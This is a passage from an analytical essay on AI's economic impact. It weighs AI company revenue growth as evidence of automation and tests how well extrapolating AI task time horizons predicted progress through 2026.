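Revenue is a rough sign of how much people use AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

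Revenue growth shows that AI use is increasing quickly, but it is very weak evidence about the level of f, because companies would not pay AI the wages of the people it replaced. Suppose revenue grew 8-fold, from roughly $20 billion a year in late 2025 to $160 billion. If AI cost as much as human labour, that revenue would pay for work worth about 0.3% of what workers worldwide earn. If AI cost a hundredth as much, the same revenue would pay for work worth $16 trillion, or about a third of all wages.

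### Whether present abilities are a guide to the future

In March 2025 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that AI's current abilities are a poor guide to its eventual economic effect, because most of the value will come from tasks it cannot yet do. The algebra of bottlenecks supports this. With σ at 1/3, full reallocation and plentiful AI, automating the first half of tasks multiplies output by 2.8, and going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by about 11 again.

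The next twenty months largely supported Erdil's point about the limits of current abilities. An estimate based on the one-hour software tasks of March 2025 would have left out agents that can do six days of research engineering. People who followed AI closely were also too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra wrote that software engineering forecasts made in mid-January already felt much too conservative about a month later. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

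Extrapolating the trend worked better than assuming AI would stay the same. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023 and 40 minutes in 2024. Continued tenfold annual growth would have given about 7 hours in 2025 and 67 hours in 2026. The actual horizon was about 6 hours in 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, although the 2026 figure comes from a harder set of tasks. The 2026 prediction was too high by about five months of progress at the current rate.

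The extrapolation succeeded for software tasks with checkable answers, and AI could already do shorter versions of those tasks. Erdil's argument is mainly about tasks AI cannot do at all, for which there is much less evidence. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but there is no comparable trend for choosing a research direction, and the software trend contains no information about how soon robots will do physical work. A forecaster who extends the time horizon to the whole economy is assuming that these other tasks will follow software after a known delay.
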